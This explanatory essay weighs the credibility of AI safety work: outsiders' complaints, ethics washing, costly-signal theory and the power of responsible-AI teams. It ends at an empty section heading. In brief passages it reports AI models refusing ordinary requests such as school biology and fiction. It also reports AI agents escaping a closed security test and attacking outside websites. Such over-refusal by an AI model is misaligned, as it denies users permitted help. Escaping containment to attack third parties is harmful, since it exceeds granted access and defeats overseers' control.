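# Whether AI safety work looks serious to outsiders, and how much its credibility should count

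## Four complaints about AI safety work, and who makes them

AI safety is research and engineering to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It covers risks ranging from chatbots helping someone build a weapon to future systems slipping out of human control. Alignment is the narrower problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the values its makers intend. Companies have used the term "responsible AI" since about 2017 for programmes that aim to make their products fair, transparent, accountable, private and safe.

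These labels have no agreed boundaries. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that people sometimes treat alignment as a separate camp and sometimes as part of AI safety or of AI ethics, the field that studies bias, discrimination and other social effects of the technology. The confusion is partly historical. Tollon and Vallor (2025), in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, trace the first AI ethics conference to 2012. Its speakers mostly discussed superintelligent machines and whether such machines would stay predictable, which most people would now call safety. After 2016, scandals over facial recognition, recruiting software and criminal sentencing shifted the meaning of "ethics" towards harms that were already happening.

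Companies then adopted a third word, "responsible". Tollon and Vallor suggest they had a business reason, since "ethics" invites open questions about justice and how to live, whereas "responsible" sounds like following the right process with the right checklist. The word has since spread well beyond industry. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for both safety and ethics, so the companies' term now also covers many of their critics. They collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field. About 95% did not engage seriously. Only 32 papers openly attacked the other side, so the quarrel over who does "real" safety, though loud on social media, is nearly absent from the research papers.

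Most people who judge AI safety work don't do it themselves. They include the general public, technologists in other fields of AI and software, and policymakers. When they hear "AI safety", they may think of a filter on chemistry questions, a biased hiring tool or human extinction, and they easily extend a complaint about one of these to the others.

### The complaints

Some critics call the work an empty show because its principles, teams and pledges don't change how a company behaves. In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. The accord was 308 words long, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, and the administration had not yet explained how it would work. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

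Others think AI safety warnings are a sales pitch. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its Mythos model was so good at finding flaws in software that only a few vetted companies could use it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, dismissed this as "fear-based marketing". Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* points out that OpenAI released its own security tool not long afterwards and restricted access to it.

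A third group finds the safeguards patronising. In July 2026 users posted screenshots in which Fable 5, another Anthropic model, appeared to refuse ordinary school biology, including how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) quotes a notice telling one user that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag harmless work. Engineers use the term over-refusal when a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. When the subject is religion or politics, the same behaviour looks like censorship. In *I used to love Claude* (2026), a writer for Android Authority described asking Claude for help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history. Claude refused, then agreed when he repeated the same prompts in a new conversation.

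Finally, some people think the feared dangers are science fiction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. He grants in the same piece that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but he objects to the extinction scenario and its five-year timeline.

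This last complaint is narrower than it used to be. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a closed security test and attacked the website Hugging Face. The Indian Express' opinion piece *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (2026) accepts that the attack took place and joins the call for caution. It objects to words such as "agents" and "messages", which it says make pattern-matching software sound like a mind. That objection is still serious, but it concerns how to describe the event, whereas a few years ago sceptics could doubt that software would do such a thing at all.

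The complaints conflict, because people who see an empty show think companies do too little, while people who resent the nannying think they do too much. OpenAI faced both complaints in November 2025. Reports had linked GPT-4o, a warm and much-loved older model, to users' suicides, and the company was running a "safety router" that moved some conversations to a different model without asking the user. When OpenAI staff took questions on Reddit, The Decoder's *OpenAI’s GPT‑5.1 Reddit AMA unraveled into a full‑blown karma massacre* counted more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical. Some users asked for a way to switch the router off. If OpenAI had agreed, it would have given everyone who thinks its safety work is for show another reason to think so.

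Yet both complaints can be true of one company, because they usually concern different pieces of work. A filter on biology questions does nothing to contain an agent in a training run. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) describes agents from leading laboratories hacking outside websites in the same months that users were complaining about filters blocking questions about caterpillars.

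Other combinations of these complaints are easier to reconcile. Anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary needs another explanation for the warnings, and profit is the obvious candidate. But the science-fiction complaint weakens the complaint that safety work is an empty show, because an empty programme does the public little harm if the danger is imaginary. Some critics avoid this problem by pointing to present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Associated Press that talk of extinction pushes aside existing dangers, such as military systems that already kill people.

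### Who makes which complaint

Critics of the industry, particularly on the left, favour the complaint that warnings about AI are a sales pitch. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. Business commentators make the same point with less hostility. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) reads the warnings as advertisements for the technology's power. Judging whether that reading is fair requires evidence about motive, which is hard to find.

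Many of the people who press the empty-show complaint hardest are insiders. Someone who believes that AI is very dangerous has more reason than anyone to be angry at a sham. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as admitting that such resignations had become "something of a cliché". Campaigners for stronger safety rules make the complaint too. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, accuses Anthropic of presenting itself as the responsible company while it circulated a draft federal bill under which an order to halt a dangerous training run would lapse after 45 days.

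Users and engineers complain that AI models nanny them, and these complaints predate the current models. *'Llama 2 went on a rampage about political correctness'* (Zhong, 2023) collected grievances about Meta's model. One user said it had refused to rename a file, calling the request harmful and unethical.

Politicians use whichever complaint suits their policy. Trump, who opposes new AI rules, has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" that serves China. That goes further than calling the risks science fiction, because it alleges bad faith. AI researchers disagree with one another. Marcus scorns predictions of extinction by 2030, while Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that a chance of extinction above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports Hinton's remark alongside a protest from the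 linguist Emily Bender, who thinks journalists treat people inside the industry as the experts and label everyone else "sceptics".

These are tendencies in what people publish, and people with a grievance publish more. The Decoder gives the same warning about Reddit, where the users who protested against the router were unusually engaged and technical. Surveys would be needed to find out how common each view is among the public.

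### Appearance and substance

None of the four complaints, however popular, settles whether the work is any good. Safety work is substantive if it changes what a model or its developer does in a way that makes a harm less likely or smaller. Outsiders may or may not believe in the work, whether or not it is substantive, so there are four cases.

| The work is | Outsiders | What follows |
|---|---|---|
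| Substantive | believe in it | People rely on a protection that exists, and the developer has a reason to pay for more. |
| Substantive | dismiss it | Users move to less guarded products, and lawmakers ignore sound warnings. |
| Empty | believe in it | People take risks they would otherwise avoid, and the pressure for real safeguards fades. |
| Empty | dismiss it | The show fools nobody, but the harm remains, and distrust spreads to sound work nearby. |

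Users' anger alone doesn't show where a safeguard belongs in this table. Some Fable 5 users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and one recommended a free rival that would answer questions about "natural cures". The screenshots don't show whether the filter was stopping dangerous requests, which would make it substantive work losing its audience, or catching only schoolwork, which would make the users right.

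False reassurance is probably the worst of the failures, because people who trust an empty safeguard have no reason to inspect it. The Carnegie Council's introduction to ethics washing quotes the ethicists Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, who worry about an "illusory sense" that companies are dealing with the issues, which is then used to justify pressing on. Harcourt's *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* compares the result to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

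Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for a British campaign against the industry, argues that after years of inflated warnings citizens "no longer know what to believe". He blames the companies, but such disbelief would also weaken a true warning from anybody.

### From greenwashing to criti-hype

Critics have borrowed most of their vocabulary from environmentalism. Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986, on the model of "whitewashing", to describe companies that advertise a concern for nature that their conduct does not support. "Ethics washing" applies the idea to technology. It means signalling a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it, though scholars still argue over what counts as sufficient. Tollon and Vallor cite a 2021 count by the philosopher Paul de Laat, who found that only half of 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines had taken any concrete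 step to put them into practice.

The term "safetywashing" came from within the safety community. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing* for people who make a project look more helpful to alignment than it is, although a reader replied that colleagues in AI ethics were already using the term in 2018. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in their own *Safetywashing*, defined it more precisely as presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. More recently, *Safety Washing*, a paper on language models in settings such as healthcare and law, applies the phrase to tests that systematically overestimate how safe a model is. The word's meaning has shifted from insincerity towards faulty measurement, so a company can now be accused of safetywashing without having deceived anyone.

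The comparison with greenwashing is imperfect. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows what the correct approach to AI safety is. Without an agreed standard, both critics and companies find it harder to prove whether a company's safety work falls short.

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives his meaning as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around the technology it attacks. Vinsel was scolding critics, including academics, who believed the sellers' boasts but called the technology bad instead of good. Jones instead uses the word for companies that criticise themselves to advertise their power. A charge of criti-hype in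 Vinsel's sense requires evidence only that the critic accepted an inflated claim, while a charge in Jones's sense also requires evidence of the company's motive.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Some evidence bears on the substance of safety work and some only on its reputation.

- The cost of a statement to whoever makes it bears on sincerity, since a cheap warning is easy to fake. A costly one can still be mistaken.
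- The power of safety staff inside a company shows whether policy reaches practice. If they can delay a product or change it, the policy has some force. Headcounts and job titles reveal much less.
- Test scores and refusal rates record how a model behaves under test. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports an argument from Anthropic in November 2026 that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may miss how models behave in real use.
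- Comparing promises with the public record shows whether companies keep their word. In July 2026, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company more than a C+ and found four of them weakening earlier commitments. A company can also keep a promise that was never worth much.
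- Pauses, withheld releases and withdrawn pledges reveal what a company does when caution costs it money, though it may have had other reasons to wait.
- The interests behind a warning can show that the speaker gains from it, which does not make the warning false.
- Surveys and experiments measure what people believe about AI and its dangers, and so bear on reputation alone.
- Laws, agencies and official speeches show which arguments governments have taken up. Governments also act for reasons of trade, rivalry and elections, so their approval is weak evidence that an argument is sound.

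## What makes a safety claim believable: the theory of costly signals

A developer that cares about safety and one that only wants to look careful can publish identical principles, so outsiders can't tell from the text which company means it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, doubts that closer reading would help, because nobody can observe an intention. The employees who draft a company's principles may believe every word, but the principles may still be a useless guide to what the company will do if nothing holds it to them.

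Outsiders would also have to be confident of many things before they could regard a developer as no danger to others, and Brundage lists them in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. The developer must not cause a catastrophe by accident, help anyone else cause one, or guard its models so poorly that a thief could use them to cause one. Its statements about risks and about the uses of its products must be accurate and complete. It must have no plans to do harm, and if that changed, outsiders would need to see signs of it early enough to act. The company holds much of the evidence, and publishing it can give away trade secrets or weaken security. Brundage cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as proof that a company's claims can be hard to verify even when they are about cars, which are far simpler than AI systems.

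### When a signal separates the sincere from the insincere

Economists studied the same problem in the job market, where every applicant claims to be capable and the employer can't tell who is. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises the solution Michael Spence published in 1973. The employer offers a higher wage to people with a certain level of education. If that education is sufficiently more costly for less capable people, only the more capable will get it, so applicants sort themselves by ability.

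Applied to safety claims, the condition is that a signal separates sincere from insincere developers when

cost to the sincere < benefit of being believed < cost to the insincere.

A costly signal makes a safety claim believable when sending it is worthwhile for a developer that means the claim but not for a pretender. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) states the second condition formally: imitation must cost the pretender at least as much as the pretender would gain by it.

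Suppose being believed is worth 10 units to any developer, in customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators. Suppose also that publishing principles costs 1 unit, and that delaying a release for more testing costs a sincere developer 6 and an insincere one 15.

| Action | Sincere developer gains | Insincere developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Publish principles and be believed | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
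| Delay a release and be believed | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 15 = −5 |

Both developers publish principles, so publishing gives readers no reason to believe either one, and neither collects the 9. Companies end up paying the 1 to avoid looking worse than their rivals. Only the sincere developer accepts the delay, so readers can believe a company that delays.

The example depends on the delay costing the sincere developer 6 and the insincere one 15, and there has to be a reason for the difference. Perhaps the sincere developer wanted the test results anyway, so it gets something it values in return for part of the lost revenue, while the insincere one gets a report it will ignore. Without some such difference, no delay could distinguish them. If delaying cost both developers 6, both would do it, and if it cost both 15, neither would. A bigger sacrifice doesn't always prove more. If costs are proportional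 to the length of the delay, a delay two thirds as long would cost the insincere developer 10, which wipes out its gain, and the sincere one only 4. A longer delay would cost the sincere developer more without making its claim more believable.

The potential cost of cheating keeps signals honest, according to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022). People often reduce the theory to the claim that honest signals are expensive. Biologists held a version of this for decades, called the handicap principle, which says that an animal's display is honest because it is costly to produce. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) calls that idea erroneous. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) makes the same correction for diplomacy, where a signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but may cost an honest one nothing.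 This is good news for AI developers, because a truthful company might spend a few weeks of staff time opening its records to an inspector, while a lying one might lose its reputation.

A harder problem with the example is that being believed may be worth more to a liar than to an honest developer. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They argue that an aggressive government has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one, because trust gives it time to reach a position from which it can attack. The same could hold for a company that plans to cut corners once regulators relax. If being believed is worth 20 to the insincere developer instead of 10, it will accept a loss of 15 from the delay.

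### How far a signal should move belief

A costly signal rarely separates sincere developers from insincere ones perfectly, because some insincere developers will send it and some sincere ones won't. A reader can account for this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The reader multiplies the prior odds that a developer is sincere by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a sincere developer is than an insincere one to have sent the signal.

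Suppose a reader thinks that 30% of developers are sincere, which makes the odds 3 to 7, or about 0.43. If 84% of sincere developers publish principles and 80% of insincere ones do too, sincere developers are 1.05 times as likely to publish. Multiplying the odds by 1.05 raises them to 0.45, so the reader's estimate of the probability that a company that publishes is sincere rises from 30% to 31%.

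Now suppose that 60% of sincere developers would accept a long delay but only 10% of insincere ones would, a ratio of six. Out of 100 developers, 18 of the 30 sincere ones and 7 of the 70 insincere ones would delay. Seeing a developer delay should therefore raise our confidence that it is sincere from 30% to 72% (18 of 25), which still leaves a 28% chance that it is insincere.

Not delaying is also evidence about a company's sincerity. Of the 75 companies that don't delay, 12 are sincere and 63 are insincere, so confidence that any one of them is sincere should fall to 16%. This is harsh on the 12 sincere companies, which may have had good reasons to release on time.

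Adding more cheap signals does not help much. Ten documents, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, would raise belief from 30% to about 41%, but only if each were independent evidence, which documents from the same communications department are not.

### Four ways to pay

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this theory to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a brief for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. Companies evidently care how others read their signals. According to Axios (2023), the brief was one source of tension between OpenAI's board, on which Toner sat, and Sam Altman, who was fired as chief executive that November and soon reinstated.

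The brief uses four mechanisms that Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, worked out for threats between states. Each mechanism is one combination of when the sender bears the cost (now or later) and whether that cost depends on the sender keeping its word.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
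| Sunk costs | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

A company can tie its hands by publicly promising to test every model before release. It loses nothing by making the promise, but breaking it damages the company's reputation if people notice and care. Patell and Guest worry that a government with overwhelming power could stop caring what others think of it. No company has that much power, but one whose customers can't easily leave risks less by breaking a promise than one with close rivals.

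Sunk costs are weaker evidence than they look, because money already spent doesn't change what a company will want to do later. A company that has built a test facility can still ignore the results. Patell and Guest therefore think sunk costs work badly for governments when the eventual prize is very large, because aggressive governments will pay them and wait. CSET also counts licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs. A requirement that binds every developer can't show which ones are sincere, though it does reveal something about the government that imposed it.

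Installment costs are paid over years, and the sender may stop paying. Quek notes that the sender may therefore need to tie its hands as well. But because a company could quit at each payment, continuing to pay for outside verification builds a record that a single large payment can't provide.

Reducible costs are those a signaler can recover, at least in part, by keeping its commitment. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model, is expensive at the start. A company that then sticks to careful development may earn some of the money back, for instance from buyers who want a system they can inspect, while a company that drops the work loses it. Patell and Guest suggest an escrow, in which a government would hand over assets and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. A safety bond for companies could work the same way. Patell and Guest admit that escrow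 is far from what governments normally do, and the forfeit would have to exceed the gain from cheating.

Quek tested whether the four mechanisms persuade people. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults to read about an imaginary Country X that threatened war over territory. Each person saw one mechanism, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

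| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Attaching a low cost to a threat did not make it more believable than a free threat, except where the sender could recover the cost. Quek suggests that a small sacrifice may look half-hearted. Threats with a high cost were believed more than free ones, although for installment costs the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

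All four groups in the first column read about a threat that cost nothing, so the threats differed only in wording. Average belief still ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than a high cost produced in three of the four experiments. If people respond to safety claims in the same way, a company could gain more from a well-phrased promise than from a real sacrifice.

That "if" is doubtful, because Quek's subjects judged a threat, whereas a safety claim is a reassurance. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder. A state that is willing to fight can often show it without giving anything up, but a peaceful state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to show that it is peaceful. Even peaceful states therefore hold back, which makes them easier for hostile states to imitate. Rising powers may also behave well only because others still constrain them, so their good behaviour today is weak evidence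 of what they will do once they are strong. Yoder writes about states, but an AI developer that still depends on regulators, investors and customers is open to the same suspicion.

### Faking, context and shifting meaning

Rosenstock uses the term "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers convey that their technology and methods are good for society. The term covers press releases, principles, test scores, audits and anything else outsiders can see, including what a company chooses not to do. Rosenstock asks how easily a company could fake these signals, how context changes their meaning, and how that meaning shifts over time.

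Rosenstock uses two animals to show that some signals are easier to fake than others. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle can't leap like that. A poisonous frog warns predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs have evolved the same colours and get the same protection. Published principles are like the colours. A long technical safety report used to be closer to the leap, because it took skilled people months to write. AI may be changing that. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* describes conditions in which AI saves weak senders more work than strong ones, so the difference in effort shrinks and both send the same signal. Rosenstock saw this happen to student essays after ChatGPT arrived.

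Context matters because a company can mislead without saying anything false. It can publish a test its model did well on and leave out a related one it did badly on. Readers who assume the company is trying to inform them will take the good score as representative. Rosenstock adds that a claim seems more disinterested when it reaches the public through a university or a government, even if the motive behind it was commercial.

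A signal's meaning changes once people are rewarded for sending it. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, describes an example from freelancing websites that let workers state, for free, how many hours a week they had available. At first this was useful, and clients sent more invitations to people who said they had plenty of time. Eventually 88.6% of workers claimed 30 hours or more, however busy they were, and those who claimed full availability accepted invitations barely more often than the rest.

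Rosenstock observes that a shopkeeper who sells two kilograms of rice as five will soon be caught, but small cheats with a loose unit such as a bushel can go on for years. "Safe" and "responsible" are much closer to the loose unit, so they can gradually lose their meaning without anyone noticing.

### Where the theory runs out

The amount a company spends on safety is a poor measure of how costly the signal is. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can give ten million to safety research whether or not its leaders care about safety, so the gift is little better as evidence than a statement of principles. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may also weigh costs differently from governments, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much a company is giving up. Conversely, a small developer that sincerely cares about safety will still release on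 time, and look insincere, if a delay would bankrupt it.

A company's sincerity can also lapse when its leaders are replaced or change their minds, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A company may have meant what it said when it built its test facility, but stopped meaning it under the next chief executive. The facility is then evidence of what the former leaders intended.

A costly signal can be useless in itself. In Spence's model, education doesn't make workers more productive, but employers can still use it to identify the more productive ones. Similarly, a developer that postponed a launch for six months without doing any testing would make a real sacrifice, but its model would be just as dangerous as before. Outsiders who applaud sacrifice for its own sake will encourage useless sacrifices like this.

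Outsiders may not see what a company gave up for safety, or may misread why it did so. A company gets no credit for quietly abandoning a risky product, and it can pass off a delay caused by a software fault as caution. Yoder describes the same confusion between states, where the receiver can't tell which concern prompted a friendly gesture and a hostile sender will encourage the flattering interpretation. Brundage proposes neutral auditors, who could vouch for a claim without publishing the evidence behind it, and rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims. Both make lying riskier while placing a much smaller burden on honest developers. However, a dishonest developer might mislead auditors by choosing which model to show them.

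Even a perfect signal of sincerity would not show that a team is competent. Rosenstock uses the philosopher Karen Jones's definition, under which a trustworthy person is competent at a task and treats other people's reliance on them as a strong reason to do it. A costly signal is evidence only of the second part. A team that cares deeply about preventing harm can still spend a year on a test that misses the danger.

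These questions are worth asking of any safety claim:

- What did it cost the company, and would it have cost a pretender more?
- How many companies that don't care about safety do the same thing?
- Who checked it, who chose and paid them, and could they have published a bad result?
- What would have happened anyway, for commercial or technical reasons?
- What does the company lose if it breaks its word, and who would notice?
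- If the claim is true, which harm becomes less likely, and how?

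## Whether responsible-AI teams have power inside companies

Many technology companies respond to doubts about their sincerity by setting up a responsible-AI team. Microsoft has an Office of Responsible AI, and Salesforce has an Office of Ethical and Humane Use. Some critics think such teams are for show, and that companies hire thoughtful people, advertise them to customers and regulators, and then build what they would have built anyway.

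### Judging conduct instead of motive

Scholars disagree about what counts as ethics washing. Some define it by motive, such as a wish to look good or to keep regulators away. Others ask only whether a company's behaviour matches the commitment it signals. Outsiders can apply this second definition more easily, because they don't need to know what the company intended. They also don't have to settle whose ethics is correct, since they measure the company against values it chose to advertise.

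Under this definition, a company that behaves badly but never claims to be ethical isn't ethics washing. Neither is a cynical company that keeps its promises, but a sincere company that can't get its engineers to follow the rules is ethics washing. The definition would be a strange way to judge a company's character, but it is a sensible way to decide whether to rely on its product.

Some philosophers who define ethics washing by behaviour have proposed a test for ethics offices, meaning any unit that works with other departments, including research and development, to bring a company's AI into line with ethical values. They argue that such an office is more than symbolic if and only if its place in the company gives it the power to make others there do something they would not otherwise have done. Influence that a head of ethics gains over engineers through personal charm doesn't count.

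Their account of power comes from strategic contingency theory, which organisation theorists put forward in 1971 to explain why some departments have more influence than others. Under the theory, an office must meet three conditions to some degree to have power. First, it must cope with uncertainty that affects other departments. An AI company doesn't know how customers will misuse a product or what regulators will object to, and an ethics office that shapes design and release decisions helps it deal with that uncertainty. Second, the office must be hard to replace, as it will be if only its staff understand both ethics and machine learning well enough to spot a risky technical choice. Third, it must be central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and that the company's main business would quickly suffer without it.

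On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would advise it on difficult subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning but would have no power to hold up a product. Its members were unpaid volunteers from outside the company, and Google's developers were free to ignore their advice. The best argument for the council is that its members may have had expertise Google lacked, but a body that meets four times a year can't do much about the uncertainty in decisions that engineers make every week.

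Google dissolved the council after nine days because people inside and outside the company objected to some of its members. The council left no record of advice, so it can be judged only on its design. The objectors made Google reverse a decision, which the council had no authority to do.

### Why safety teams struggle to become central

Centrality is probably the hardest condition for a safety team to meet. Work would stop within weeks if a company closed its payroll department, but closing its safety team might well let products ship sooner, and any harm could take years to appear. A safety team becomes central only when something makes the company need it, such as a rule that no product can launch without the team's approval.

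Pressure for such a rule can come from customers who refuse to buy unchecked products, or from governments. The European Union's AI Act, for example, will require assessments of high-risk systems before companies can sell them. Pressure can also come from people the company would struggle to replace, such as big investors or engineers with rare skills. All of these pressures are hard to keep up. Customers rarely know what happens inside a company, and politicians may depend on technology firms for campaign money.

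The "if and only if" in the test is too strong. An ethics office might do nothing but put up posters about social responsibility, and a researcher might read one and drop a harmful feature. The office would then have done some good without having any power. Defenders of the test accept that this could happen, and say only that a powerless office is a common route to ethics washing, not proof of it. But if the posters changed a product, the office was not merely symbolic, so power can't be strictly necessary. Power makes an office's influence reliable, so that it doesn't depend on who happens to see a poster.

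Power doesn't guarantee good conduct either. An office may have authority but too few staff to review more than a fraction of a large company's products. It may enforce its principles except when a deadline is close. Executives may capture it, so that it insists on proper consent from research subjects while helping to hide misconduct elsewhere.

The same philosophers offer questions that a journalist, auditor or regulator could ask a company about its ethics office. To establish whether the office is genuine, the questioner would ask which values it promotes and whether it turns them into specific requirements for engineers. To judge its power, the questioner would ask whether projects need its approval, whether it has ever refused a project, and whether other departments obey it. The remaining questions are meant to catch offices that are underfunded, selective or captured. They cover the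 office's budget, its size relative to the development teams, its staff's qualifications, and whether anyone outside it can check its work.

On this view, a company that advertises its ethics should answer these questions, and declining to answer is a reason to suspect ethics washing but doesn't prove it. Convincing answers should count only slightly in the company's favour until someone has checked them, because a communications department can write thoughtfully about a veto that nobody has ever used. The question about past refusals is the most useful, since a truthful answer has to name a project.

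### What staff say about their own authority

Companies seldom publish information about this, so researchers have asked their staff. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019, 21 of them based in the United States, from 19 organisations. The interviewees included lawyers, engineers and product managers. More than half worked on responsible AI without a team, and 11 of the 26 did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

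Most said their organisations acted only under pressure from the press or the law. Some used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a flaw. Many had trouble showing that their work had achieved anything, because their employers measured success in clicks, new users and revenue. Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups independently recommended that people at many levels of a company be able to veto AI systems without being overruled. They put this at the top of their list, which suggests that they did not already have such a veto.

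Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found similar problems at companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. They observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars, and interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI workers at technology companies. They also interviewed four machine learning workers with no such role, who were among the 25, to learn how ethics staff look to their colleagues.

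The ethics staff had no authority to require changes before a launch, and this hindered them more than hostility did. Colleagues mostly said they were happy to help, but a former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of somebody's product. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after a model was trained, when a correction would mean missing a deadline. One intern's job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, but he never saw evidence that concrete while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams, and each reorganisation broke up relationships that ethics staff relied on in place of authority.

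Ali and colleagues describe this as decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does or achieves. Staff may simply ignore the policy or, less obviously, follow it with little effect on the outcome it was meant to improve. In the second case, a company can truthfully report that it held its fairness reviews even though its products are as unfair as before. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics especially prone to this second kind of decoupling because the results are hard to measure.

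They also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. Six replies from acquaintances are weak evidence, but a responsible-AI team can't be central to a company if the people in charge of its products don't know the team exists.

### Whether the teams have grown stronger

Responsible-AI work has become more formal since those interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work, published between 2019 and August 2025. Early studies mostly describe lone advocates who found bias by accident or raised it in casual conversation. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialised jobs, regular fairness testing, and oversight committees. At some companies good documentation now counts towards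 an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they said people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. Staff still have little time and few colleagues, and their leaders push back when a safeguard would cost money or delay a launch. The number counts studies in which the complaint came up, so it doesn't show what share of companies have the problem. Researchers also tend to ask about problems. Ali and colleagues, for example, told participants beforehand that they were interested in barriers and challenges, so participants could be expected to mention some.

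Executives also report a gap between responsible-AI policy and practice. Jacques Bughin's 2024 survey covered more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. According to Deng and colleagues, respondents broadly agreed that their companies had responsible-AI policies, but the companies struggled to put published guidelines into practice. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* (2025) cites the same survey as evidence of decoupling, because companies had overengineered their principles and few had put them into practice extensively. Executives have an incentive to describe their companies favourably, so this admission is stronger evidence than the same complaint from an overworked ethics team.

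The pattern is much older than AI. Ruster compares it with the findings of a study of the 1,000 largest American companies as of 1994. Nearly all had adopted low-cost measures such as an ethics code, but they varied widely in how far they acted on it. Deng and colleagues point to research on how American anti-discrimination law led firms to create professional human resources departments with formal procedures, which courts came to accept as evidence of good faith even where little else had changed. More job titles and committees at AI companies could therefore mean that responsible-AI teams are stronger or just that they look stronger, and the only way to tell is to check which decisions those committees change.

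Even a team with a veto could fail for lack of skill. More than 120 of the studies also found that people responsible for this work lacked expertise or training. In one, people trying to make a model fairer deleted the data on sex. This was a mistake because a model can often infer sex from other details, and deleting the data makes unequal treatment harder to detect.

### Who talks to researchers

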